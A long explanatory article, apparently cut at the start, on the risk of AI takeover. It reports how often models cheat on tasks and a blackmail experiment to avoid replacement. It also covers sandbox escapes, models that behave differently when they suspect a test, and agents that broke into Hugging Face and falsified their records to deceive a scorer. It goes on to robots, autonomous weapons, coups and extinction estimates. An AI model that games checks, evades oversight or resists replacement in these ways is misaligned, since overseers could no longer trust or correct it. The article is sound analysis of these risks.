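| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models and cheats least, so greater ability evidently doesn't have to lead to cheating. Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8 to 63 percent, which suggests that the details of training matter a great deal. But even an agent that cheated in only 0.8 percent of a million daily tasks would cheat 8,000 times a day.

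None of this behaviour, including deleting the wrong file, is power-seeking. Cawley (2026) reports a concern in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents could also cheat when more is at stake. An agent that will deceive a scoring program to finish a storage task might also deceive the software that checks it for hidden goals.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts individually. With the ordinary instructions, 37 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating. A detailed list of forbidden behaviour, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33 percent to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions,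 and the warnings made four models cheat more. Earlier audits of a well-known hacking benchmark had found far less cheating, in one case in only 0.3 percent of the records. The measured rate depends on which tasks researchers choose and how closely they check for cheating.

### When a model suspects a test

The best-known experiments on misbehaviour are now mainly of historical interest. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. The models learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96 percent of runs, and models from several other companies did so almost as often. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure is not an estimate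 of how often AI would blackmail people in real life.

Newer Claude models almost never resort to blackmail in this test. That is an improvement, but the experiment became famous, and a model whose training data describes it may recognise it. More recent tests use different situations. In one, Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

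Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was in a test. Anthropic admits that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by the British government, 96 percent of the time a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation.

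If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, researchers can underestimate how often it will misbehave in real use. For example, suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 cases and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in two of the remaining four. Researchers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 percent, but the rate could be 50 percent in real use, where the model had no reason to suspect a test.

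A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave just as well when it doesn't, but the published figures for Mythos 5.2 don't show whether it would. The blackmail experiments are a reason for caution. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in less than 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Those statements may not have reflected what determined its behaviour, but the difference is large enough that a low rate of bad behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspects a test than when it doesn't.

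### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Unlike the fictional email scenario, this was an attack on a real company, and nobody had set it up to see whether the agents would do it. The known damage was limited, but OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

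The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the idea that the agents had rebelled. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in an interview reported in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In his view, the system had simply cheated on its task. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed that there was no sign of malicious goals. But he thought the word "rogue" was fair, because the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended and hacking another company was obviously not an acceptable way to complete the task.

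Woodward is right that the agents were trying to do well on the test OpenAI had given them. But the argument from instrumental convergence requires only an ordinary goal and an obstacle to it, not rebellion or malice. A student who burgles the examiner's office to learn how the marking works is only trying to pass the exam, as instructed, but the school would still be foolish to trust that student with the keys to the building.

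Woodward also spoke in July, when the agents appeared to be looking for the answers to the test. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the August investigation found the agents already had a way to produce correct answers. They wanted to learn about the automated scorer so that they could pass those answers off as legitimately obtained, and they worked on falsifying the records of their actions. They were therefore trying to defeat a form of oversight, although they did it for a test score.

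Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. She wrote in August that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. In the earlier cases, one agent typically altered a test or looked up an answer. In July, hundreds of agents worked together on long projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Cotra thinks another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a lasting hidden operation.

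"Halfway" is a judgement about how far the agents' behaviour had changed. It does not mean that half the obstacles to a takeover are gone, and getting from the break-in to a takeover requires several more assumptions:

- The agents would need goals that outlast a task. In July they wanted a good score, and once they had it they would have had no obvious use for control of OpenAI.
- They would have to hide from people. Cotra accepts that these agents were not trying very hard to do so, though she thinks they easily could have if they had been focused on fooling human investigators.
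- They would need enough skill to stay hidden while defenders searched for them, which is exactly what AISI's network test did not measure.
- The company would have to keep giving AI systems more authority despite the warning. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions and strengthened the isolation of its tests.

Some of these assumptions could come true together. Companies want agents that pursue goals over months, and a more capable agent would probably also be better at hiding. But Cotra compares only two points in time, too few to establish that the next six months will bring as large a jump as the last six. When METR published its findings, Cotra wrote that by November she considered the evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic a much more important update about AI risk than the attack.

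The circumstances of the break-in also help show when agents misbehave. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that they behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a very large amount of computation to use on it. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among the hardest 22 percent. Most chatbot users will never create such conditions, but AI companies will, because they want to give their agents the hardest research problems and let them work for weeks.

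### How far alignment training carries over

Low cheating rates in the best models are some evidence that developers can train misbehaviour away. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but concedes that it misses some, especially as its models become more capable and their training tasks more complex. The risk of a takeover depends on whether good behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others that the developers did not foresee.

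Training an AI to behave well in one kind of situation sometimes improves its behaviour in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested it in fictional dilemmas where it had to act. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, even though advising someone is very different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

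The more obvious method, training a model directly on cases that resembled the test, worked less well. The model's score on that test improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not, because it had only learned to handle a particular kind of dilemma. A developer who relied on the test score alone would have thought the model was safer than it was.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The striking success that Kutasov and colleagues found is compatible with this, since one success does not show that the method works everywhere. But Lindsey's judgement covers a wider range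 of attempts, so it is probably the better guide to what developers can expect from a new training method.

An opportunity to take over would be very unfamiliar to a model, and a capable model may recognise that any simulation of one is fictional. To resist a real opportunity, a model would need values that hold up in circumstances very different from its training, which researchers have so far demonstrated in only a few experiments.

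## Could robots or autonomous weapons overthrow people?

In fiction, machines usually take over by force. The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* come to despise the people they work for and kill almost all of them. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with armed machines for decades, until a human resistance defeats it.

In researchers' scenarios, the AI system usually takes resources that people need because it has another use for them, not because it hates people. Stephen Hawking compared this in 2015 to an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant without having anything against ants. A system that could plan a takeover would wait until it was likely to win, so the attempt would probably succeed or fail quickly rather than lead to a long war. Bostrom attributes the difference between films and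 these scenarios to a "good story bias", because a sudden and total defeat makes a poor film.

Skynet's motive is less far-fetched than its methods. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it attacks because its operators try to switch it off, which fits the argument from instrumental convergence. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) has a more plausible method. The American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles, and the computer threatens to fire them at anyone who disobeys, so it doesn't need an army of robots.

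### Does an AI system need robots to take over?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that an AI system would not need robots to take over. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each started with the power of one person and gained a substantial share of all the power in the world by getting other people to act for them, not through physical strength. An AI system could do the same with persuasion, blackmail and stolen money, and could keep copies of itself on other computers to protect against being switched off.

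But those rulers used words to gain armies, which then did the fighting. Their power also lasted only as long as people kept working for them. The robots in *R.U.R.* depend on people too, but they realize this only after killing them, when nobody is left who knows how to make robots.

A real AI system would run into trouble sooner, because it would need people to operate power stations, deliver fuel, repair cables after storms and replace broken servers. Without them, most electricity grids would fail long before the chips wore out. Even with power, if a tenth of the servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 35 percent would still work after ten years and 12 percent after twenty. Chips would be the hardest part to replace, because the most advanced ones depend on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to build, using parts from thousands of suppliers.

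Ord's argument holds despite this objection, but an AI system that gained control without robots might still need people. It could keep them working, by paying or threatening them, while it built machines to replace them. This is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*, where the AI systems turn on people only after they have enough robots. The state of robotics therefore affects how soon an AI system could do without human workers, even if robots are never used as weapons. Until then, people could in principle refuse to work for it if they knew what it was doing and could act together.

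### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Most are mechanical arms that stay in one place. According to SemiAnalysis' *Robotics levels of autonomy*, ordinary ones have no computer vision and keep moving if a person steps in the way, so factories enclose them in cells with emergency-stop buttons and light beams that detect intruders. An arm like this could kill a worker but couldn't leave the building, so it would matter in a takeover for what it manufactures.

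There are fewer mobile robots. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, the IFR's largest category.

Humanoid robots are rarer still but growing fastest. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipped in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put the figure for the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000. By the end of September the total for the year had passed 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) ("World shipments of humanoid robots exceed 38,000"). Forecasts differ widely. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects shipments of more than 510,000 by 2030, while Omdia thinks they could pass a million a year in the early 2030s.

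Few of these humanoids do useful work yet. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, together about 4,000 machines.

### What robots can do reliably

Robots are now good at some single, repeated tasks. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one that separates pieces of fabric in Chinese garment factories and succeeds 97 percent of the time when the product and fabric type stay the same. Another robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. On a line that makes seat-belt parts, the same model cut the time to tap a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. The manufacturers reported these figures themselves, and the conditions suited the machines.

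The robots can fail when a material or routine changes. Lou Lingtong, who runs the company behind the fabric robot, told Xinhua that humanoids still can't run an entire production flow without people. He expects companies to work until 2028 on proving that robots can handle individual steps, and to start coordinating robots across several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030.

Teaching robots new movements is slow too. For *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), Reuters visited a training centre in southern China with more than 100 humanoids, where a dozen people in headsets guide some of the robots through jobs such as packing noodles and making coffee. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, while an experienced one needs about 50. Tang Wenbin, head of a Chinese robotics company, called much of what the industry shows "dancing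 disguised as working".

Repairing a power station is much harder than sorting fabric, because each fault is different and each repair takes many steps. A robot that succeeded at each step 97 percent of the time would complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 40 percent of the time. It could retry some failed steps, but not one that had damaged a turbine. On this evidence, an AI system that lost its human workers today could not keep its own electricity running for long.

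### Driverless cars on the freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis, which give more than half a million rides a week in American cities, show how well machines can cope outside a factory. Waymo analysed over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

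Yet on 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, and one still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

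A fleet can evidently be safer than people on an average day and still fail in a situation that most drivers would understand at once. The car that tried to pass the police had probably misread an unusual scene, and as far as anyone knows, it was not rebelling. It matters more for a takeover that several cars made the same kind of mistake. Cars that share software also share its faults, so one fault can affect many cars, unlike a single human driver's misreading of a road closure.

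The shared software also helped people, because Waymo could take its whole fleet off the freeways with one decision. Nobody could do that with half a million human drivers. But an attacker or a misaligned AI system that gained control of that software could also command the whole fleet at once.

### Robots that build robots

Robot numbers could grow much faster if robots took over the work of making them. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use the title phrase for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. It is the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion in software.

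Davidson and MacAskill's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the growth into three phases. First, AI systems direct human workers. Then robots replace the workers, and the factories can copy themselves without people. Finally, machines assemble products with atomic precision, a technology that doesn't yet exist.

How fast a robot population could grow depends on how much work it takes to make a robot. Suppose it takes 8,000 hours of robot labour, including a share of the labour for the mines, factories and power stations involved. A robot that works 8,000 hours a year can then make one copy of itself a year, so the population doubles every year. If better designs cut the work to 2,000 hours, the population doubles about every three months.

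To get from 100,000 robots to 1 billion, the number must grow 10,000-fold:

number of doublings = log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 13.3

The starting figure is realistic. If humanoid shipments merely hold at this year's level, the world will have more than 100,000 of them during 2027. The time they would take to reach a billion varies enormously with the length of a doubling:

| Time for each doubling | Time from 100,000 to 1 billion robots |
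|---|---|
| 8 years, the current pace for industrial robots | 106 years |
| 1 year | 13.3 years |
| 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 week | 3 months |

Davidson and MacAskill take even weekly doublings seriously, and argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to think so is that industry can grow by copying. Twice as many robots, factories and mines can make twice as many robots without new ideas, while better software needs new ideas, which get harder to find.

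### Materials, energy and factories

Robots can be copied only while every material they need is available. Special materials would be a bigger obstacle than bulk ones. A billion robots at 70 kilograms each would weigh 70 million tonnes, less than 4 percent of the steel the world makes in a year. But if each robot had two kilograms of rare-earth magnets in its motors, a billion of them would use up several years of the world's current magnet production.

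Energy would be a serious constraint but not a decisive one. If each robot drew 500 watts on average, a billion of them would need about a seventh of the world's current electricity generation. Their factories and the data centres that ran their software would need more. Power companies could add that much supply over 13 years, but adding it within three would be very hard.

The time it takes to build factories is the strongest reason to doubt the faster rows of the table. If the number of robots doubled every three months, half of them would be built in the last three months. That is 500 million robots weighing about 35 million tonnes in total, roughly the weight of vehicles the world's car industry produces in the same time. That industry took more than a century to reach its present size, and SemiAnalysis notes that a single large car assembly line can take years to build. However many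 robots are available to work in factories, production cannot keep doubling every three months until they can build new factories in weeks.

A comment on *The industrial explosion* mentions a much rougher, historical argument from Epoch AI. After the invention of farming, growth reached about 30-fold before population became a bottleneck. At that ratio, 100,000 robots would become about 3 million, not a billion. The commenter considers this argument weaker than an analysis of specific bottlenecks, and adds that Epoch itself probably expects growth to go further.

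Annual doublings therefore look possible once robots can do the whole job, which they are far from doing now. Doubling every three months would require transforming construction as well as robotics, and doubling every week would require technology that nobody has demonstrated. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a few days, but it needs only water, light and a few nutrients, whereas robots need parts such as chips from Taiwan.

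People might still own and control every robot after an industrial explosion, so it would not by itself be a takeover. But it would remove the dependence on human workers and could upset the balance of power between countries. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world and so gain a decisive strategic advantage. If a country with a fifth of the world's output doubled its economy every year while everyone else grew by 3 percent a year, it would out-produce all the others combined in a little over two years. Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in industrial growth, and could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. A government that expected this would be reluctant to slow its robot factories for safety reasons.

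### Autonomous weapons

Armed machines don't require an industrial explosion. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person's approval. The war in Ukraine has given armies a reason to want such weapons, because both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can finish an attack by itself can still do so when its link is jammed, but its pilot can't call it back.

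The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. It aims for the command to start operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 that DefenseScoop reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

International rules will probably take longer. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing them. Experts have two years to draft a text, so they could finish about a year after the American command starts work. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing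 to a treaty* (2026).

Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with nuclear inspections. A Cold War treaty banned one of two missiles that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a similar instrument for AI. A software update could let a drone attack without its pilot's approval, and the drone would look and weigh the same afterwards. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

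Fujimoto and Benz favour more research on verification. For now, they see promise in confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI so that rivals are less likely to misread each other. These measures could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but they would do less about a machine that stopped obeying its own side.

Some experiments have tested AI in command roles. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, AI disobeyed its supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Developers have since replaced these models with far more capable ones, so we can't infer from these results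 how often current systems would do the same. The results show that an AI system can start a war in a simulation without any wish for power.

The United States plans to connect AI to its command systems. Its joint command strategy has AI sort incoming information so that commanders can decide faster, and it also aims to integrate nuclear command and communications. Unlike in *Colossus*, a person would still decide whether to fire. But a commander with a few minutes to decide may have only an AI system's account of events.

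### One fault in every machine

It is hard to persuade a whole human army to revolt at once. If a general needs ten battalions to join, and each commander has a 5 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten agree is about one in ten trillion. Real officers influence one another, so the true figure would be higher, but the general would still have to win over many people without anyone reporting the plot.

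If ten squadrons of drones run the same software, and that software has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that would turn them against their owners, the chance that all ten turn is also 5 percent. The fault could be a goal the system picked up in training or a back door planted by an enemy. Breaking in to plant one may be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra got into AISI's hardest test network for a median of $168, although nobody was defending that network.

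Civilian robots have the same weakness. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Most of these robots have little military use today, but a fault in either company's software could affect thousands of them at once.

Armies could reduce the risk by buying software from several developers and making sure that no single update or password worked on every machine. These precautions would raise costs and make it harder for units to coordinate, so armies would be tempted to skip them during an arms race.

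The most dependable limits on a robot uprising are physical. Most small drones fly for less than an hour on a battery, and people recharge them and load their explosives. If a large drone force turned on its owners tomorrow, it could kill many people in a day but would then run out of power and ammunition. To keep control, it would need depots, workshops and factories run by other machines, which no army has yet. A literal robot uprising is therefore out of reach for now, but it would become more plausible as armed forces automated their supply lines as well as their weapons.

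### Obedient machines and coups

People could also use obedient robots to end self-government. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Robots programmed to obey the plotters would have stormed it.

In Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways to obtain such loyalty. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer to one person. An executive at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, and those models could pass it on to the military systems they helped design. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan the coup and disable its opponents' computers.

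None of this would be an AI takeover, because people would still be in control. Better alignment could even help the plotters, who need machines that reliably obey them.

However, a comment on the study argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the seizure, and could not easily have people monitor it. For example, they could not ask officers whether the drones were behaving strangely, as an ordinary government can, because they would be hiding the plot from those officers.

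Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. But a weapon that refuses unlawful orders has to judge which orders are lawful, and people would not want an army of machines that enforced their own reading of the constitution. A narrower and safer rule would be for a machine to do nothing when it doubts that an order is lawful, which would deny plotters its help without giving it any power of its own. The drawback is that an enemy who learned how to make the machines doubt their orders could halt an entire army.

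## Would people survive a takeover?

Losing control and dying out are different outcomes, though writers often conflate them. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and gives extinction as an example. Extinction would end human influence, but people could also lose their influence and survive. The two outcomes are linked because a takeover would remove a safeguard against extinction. As Bales points out, people who care whether humanity survives now make many of the decisions that affect its survival.

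### When powerful AI systems would disempower people

Bales shows that AI systems gaining power doesn't necessarily mean that people lose it, because "power" has two senses. Instrumental convergence concerns the ability to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer gains this ability by becoming rich, and the patients gain it by becoming healthy. Only the second sense, illegitimate power over other people, always leaves someone else worse off.

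An AI system might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only if the system's abilities fall in a middle range. A weak system could not control people, while a very strong one would have no use for their work, and people would pose little threat to it. Even in the middle range, a system would use force only if force worked better than trade. War harms the winner too, and people could defend themselves with other AI systems.

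AI systems could also disempower people without controlling them, by taking the resources people need. This is most likely if a system's goals are open-ended, such as making as much money as possible, because it could always use more resources.

Bales ends with ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment relies:

1. Some AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals will cover long periods and large scales.
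3. People will not control the goals well enough to make them compatible with human flourishing.
4. The goals will give the systems a reason to seek power.
5. Some systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks.
6. Systems with goals will outnumber people.
7. People will voluntarily give them a lot of power.
8. Some systems will be able to control people while still needing their labour or fearing their resistance.
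9. Force will serve those systems better than cooperation.
10. AI systems will seek power in situations where their gain is other people's loss.

People could lose most of their power even if some of these claims were false, and might keep it even if all were true. An AI system that took everyone's land and energy, for example, would not need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Recent events support some of the claims more than others. Companies already give AI agents goals and growing authority, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a good test score, a much more limited goal than acquiring unlimited resources.

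### Extinction as a side effect

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would probably die as a by-product of industrial growth. People now use about 20 terawatts of power on average. Suppose, for example, that machines doubled that every year with power sources that add heat to the planet, such as nuclear fusion. After seven years, the waste heat would warm the Earth more than a doubling of carbon dioxide would. After 13 years, it would roughly equal the energy arriving from the Sun, and the oceans would eventually boil. Solar panels would add less heat, but they would compete with farms for land. Mines and factories would compete with people for water and materials.

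Competition among AI systems could make this harder to avoid. A single system in full control could expand more slowly to protect people, but if several were competing, any that slowed down might lose resources to the others.

### Why an AI system might spare people

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI system's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the system planned to use the resources of many galaxies over billions of years, that delay would reduce the total by well under a billionth. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough for the system to spare them. But that preference might not protect much else, because the system could keep people in a shelter while it destroyed the rest of the living world.

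An AI system might pick up such a wish in training, or it might expect a reward for sparing people. Greenblatt suggests that the reward could come from aliens the system later meets, among others. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that some such motive would exist, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. For example, the system might be impatient or never get round to such a minor priority. That leaves a chance of about 70 percent (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough.

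One reader of Greenblatt's notes thinks the chance that AI would care even a little is no more than 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, the same calculation gives 12 percent.

A mild preference for keeping people alive also doesn't guarantee them even a tiny share of an AI system's resources. Someone who mildly likes wildflowers may still build a car park on the only meadow in town. Similarly, an AI system might prefer a world with people to one without them, other things being equal, but still give them up for an extra galaxy. Needing only a small fraction of the system's resources protects people only if the system is willing to give up that fraction, however much else it could do with it. Humans do sometimes show this kind of restraint, and few would exterminate a peaceful alien civilisation to gain one more galaxy.

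Greenblatt's overall guess is that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of this. Killing to gain or keep power accounts for about five, and an active wish to harm people for about four. If humanity survived, he would still expect about 35 percent of people to die:

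expected share of people killed = 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* likewise puts the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover closer to 50 percent than 99 percent. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The estimates depend heavily on whether a misaligned system would care about people at all, which nobody has been able to test.

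### Could AI kill everyone deliberately?

In 2025 a team at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that the team could not rule it out. The team concluded that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, but that pandemics and extreme climate change were plausible threats to everyone. In every scenario, an AI system would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, and persuade people to help while hiding its actions. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed, which no AI system could do today without human workers.

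The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, at any speed. The Dutch regained their freedom because other countries defeated Germany, but humanity would have no outside ally.

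This objection doesn't refute RAND's main finding, since killing everyone is still much harder than defeating them. But it does show that we can infer little about how hard a takeover would be from how hard extinction would be. The finding that extinction could not happen by accident applies to attacks, not to industrial growth directed by machines already in charge.

### The comparison with Native Americans

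The writer Scott Alexander describes a more peaceful possibility on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In it, many AI systems with different goals come to control most of the economy but find it useful to keep property law and some form of government. People end up like Native Americans in the United States today, poor and with little political power but protected by the same laws as everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo told Alexander that something like this had only about a 5 percent chance of working.

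Alexander asks why other Americans do not take the land that Native Americans still have. Some would find it morally wrong, a fight could do more harm than the land is worth, and other minorities would fear being next. AI systems might or might not have similar moral objections. People could make a fight harmful to the AI systems at first, but that protection would weaken as machines took over the economy and perhaps the armed forces.

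Whether people would have allies among the AI systems is harder to predict. If every copy of a company's model had the same values, a few large factions might sign treaties with one another and leave people out. If the systems that ran factories, traffic and missile defence had different goals, more of them might support laws that protected the weak, and some might also care about people.

The comparison is most convincing in explaining how people could lose power despite seeing the danger. Native leaders often knew that Europeans threatened their independence, but invited them into local wars because their rivals had European allies. The United States and China could each turn to unreliable AI systems because the other was using them.

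The European colonization of North America is not a reassuring precedent for surviving a takeover. The Native population of what is now the United States fell from several million, by most estimates, to about 240,000 in 1900, and some peoples disappeared entirely. European settlers also needed clean air, fresh water and a mild climate, so they had their own reasons to keep the land habitable, which machines might not have.

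### Could legal rights make peace more attractive?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is its owner's property, so the owner can delete or retrain it if its goals are inconvenient. A capable system would have a reason to strike first, and people who knew this would too. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

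| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked.

To prevent conflict between people and AI systems, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. A legal right not to be deleted would not prevent conflict, because it would burden people and AI systems would therefore expect them to withdraw it. A peace treaty would also fail, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

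If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Peace is then the better choice, as long as the trading has no fixed end and each side expects the other to keep the peace. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first.

The model's case for peace also depends on the AI system being very patient. If the system values each trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than it would gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but at this rate no number of trades would be enough. Their figures are only illustrative, so this doesn't show that peace would fail, only that the benefits of trade don't necessarily outweigh those of conquest.

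A more serious objection is that trade could make AI systems rich enough to win a war with few losses. Salib and Goldstein reply that even very capable systems would lose valuable resources in a war and might still gain from human work through comparative advantage. They would grant the rights only if AI systems did not use their wealth to become more dangerous, and would withhold any right to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying. But these conditions work only while people can enforce them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an overwhelmingly powerful system, and that a system short of energy would do best to seize the power supply and let people starve.

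Rights might be most useful earlier, while AI systems still have something to fear. Alexander discusses an amnesty in which misaligned systems that turned themselves in would receive some of what they wanted, such as their own data centre. Researchers could then study what had gone wrong in training. Kokotajlo worried mainly that people would break the promise. Enforceable contracts could make that less likely.

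### Would a peaceful handover be acceptable?

A minority of writers would accept a future run by AI, or even welcome it, if power changed hands peacefully. They point out that many of the aristocrats who lost power in the Industrial Revolution continued to live well while other people gained. People could live off property and investments, as pensioners do. These writers also argue that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and that it would be arbitrary to favour human minds just because they are biological.

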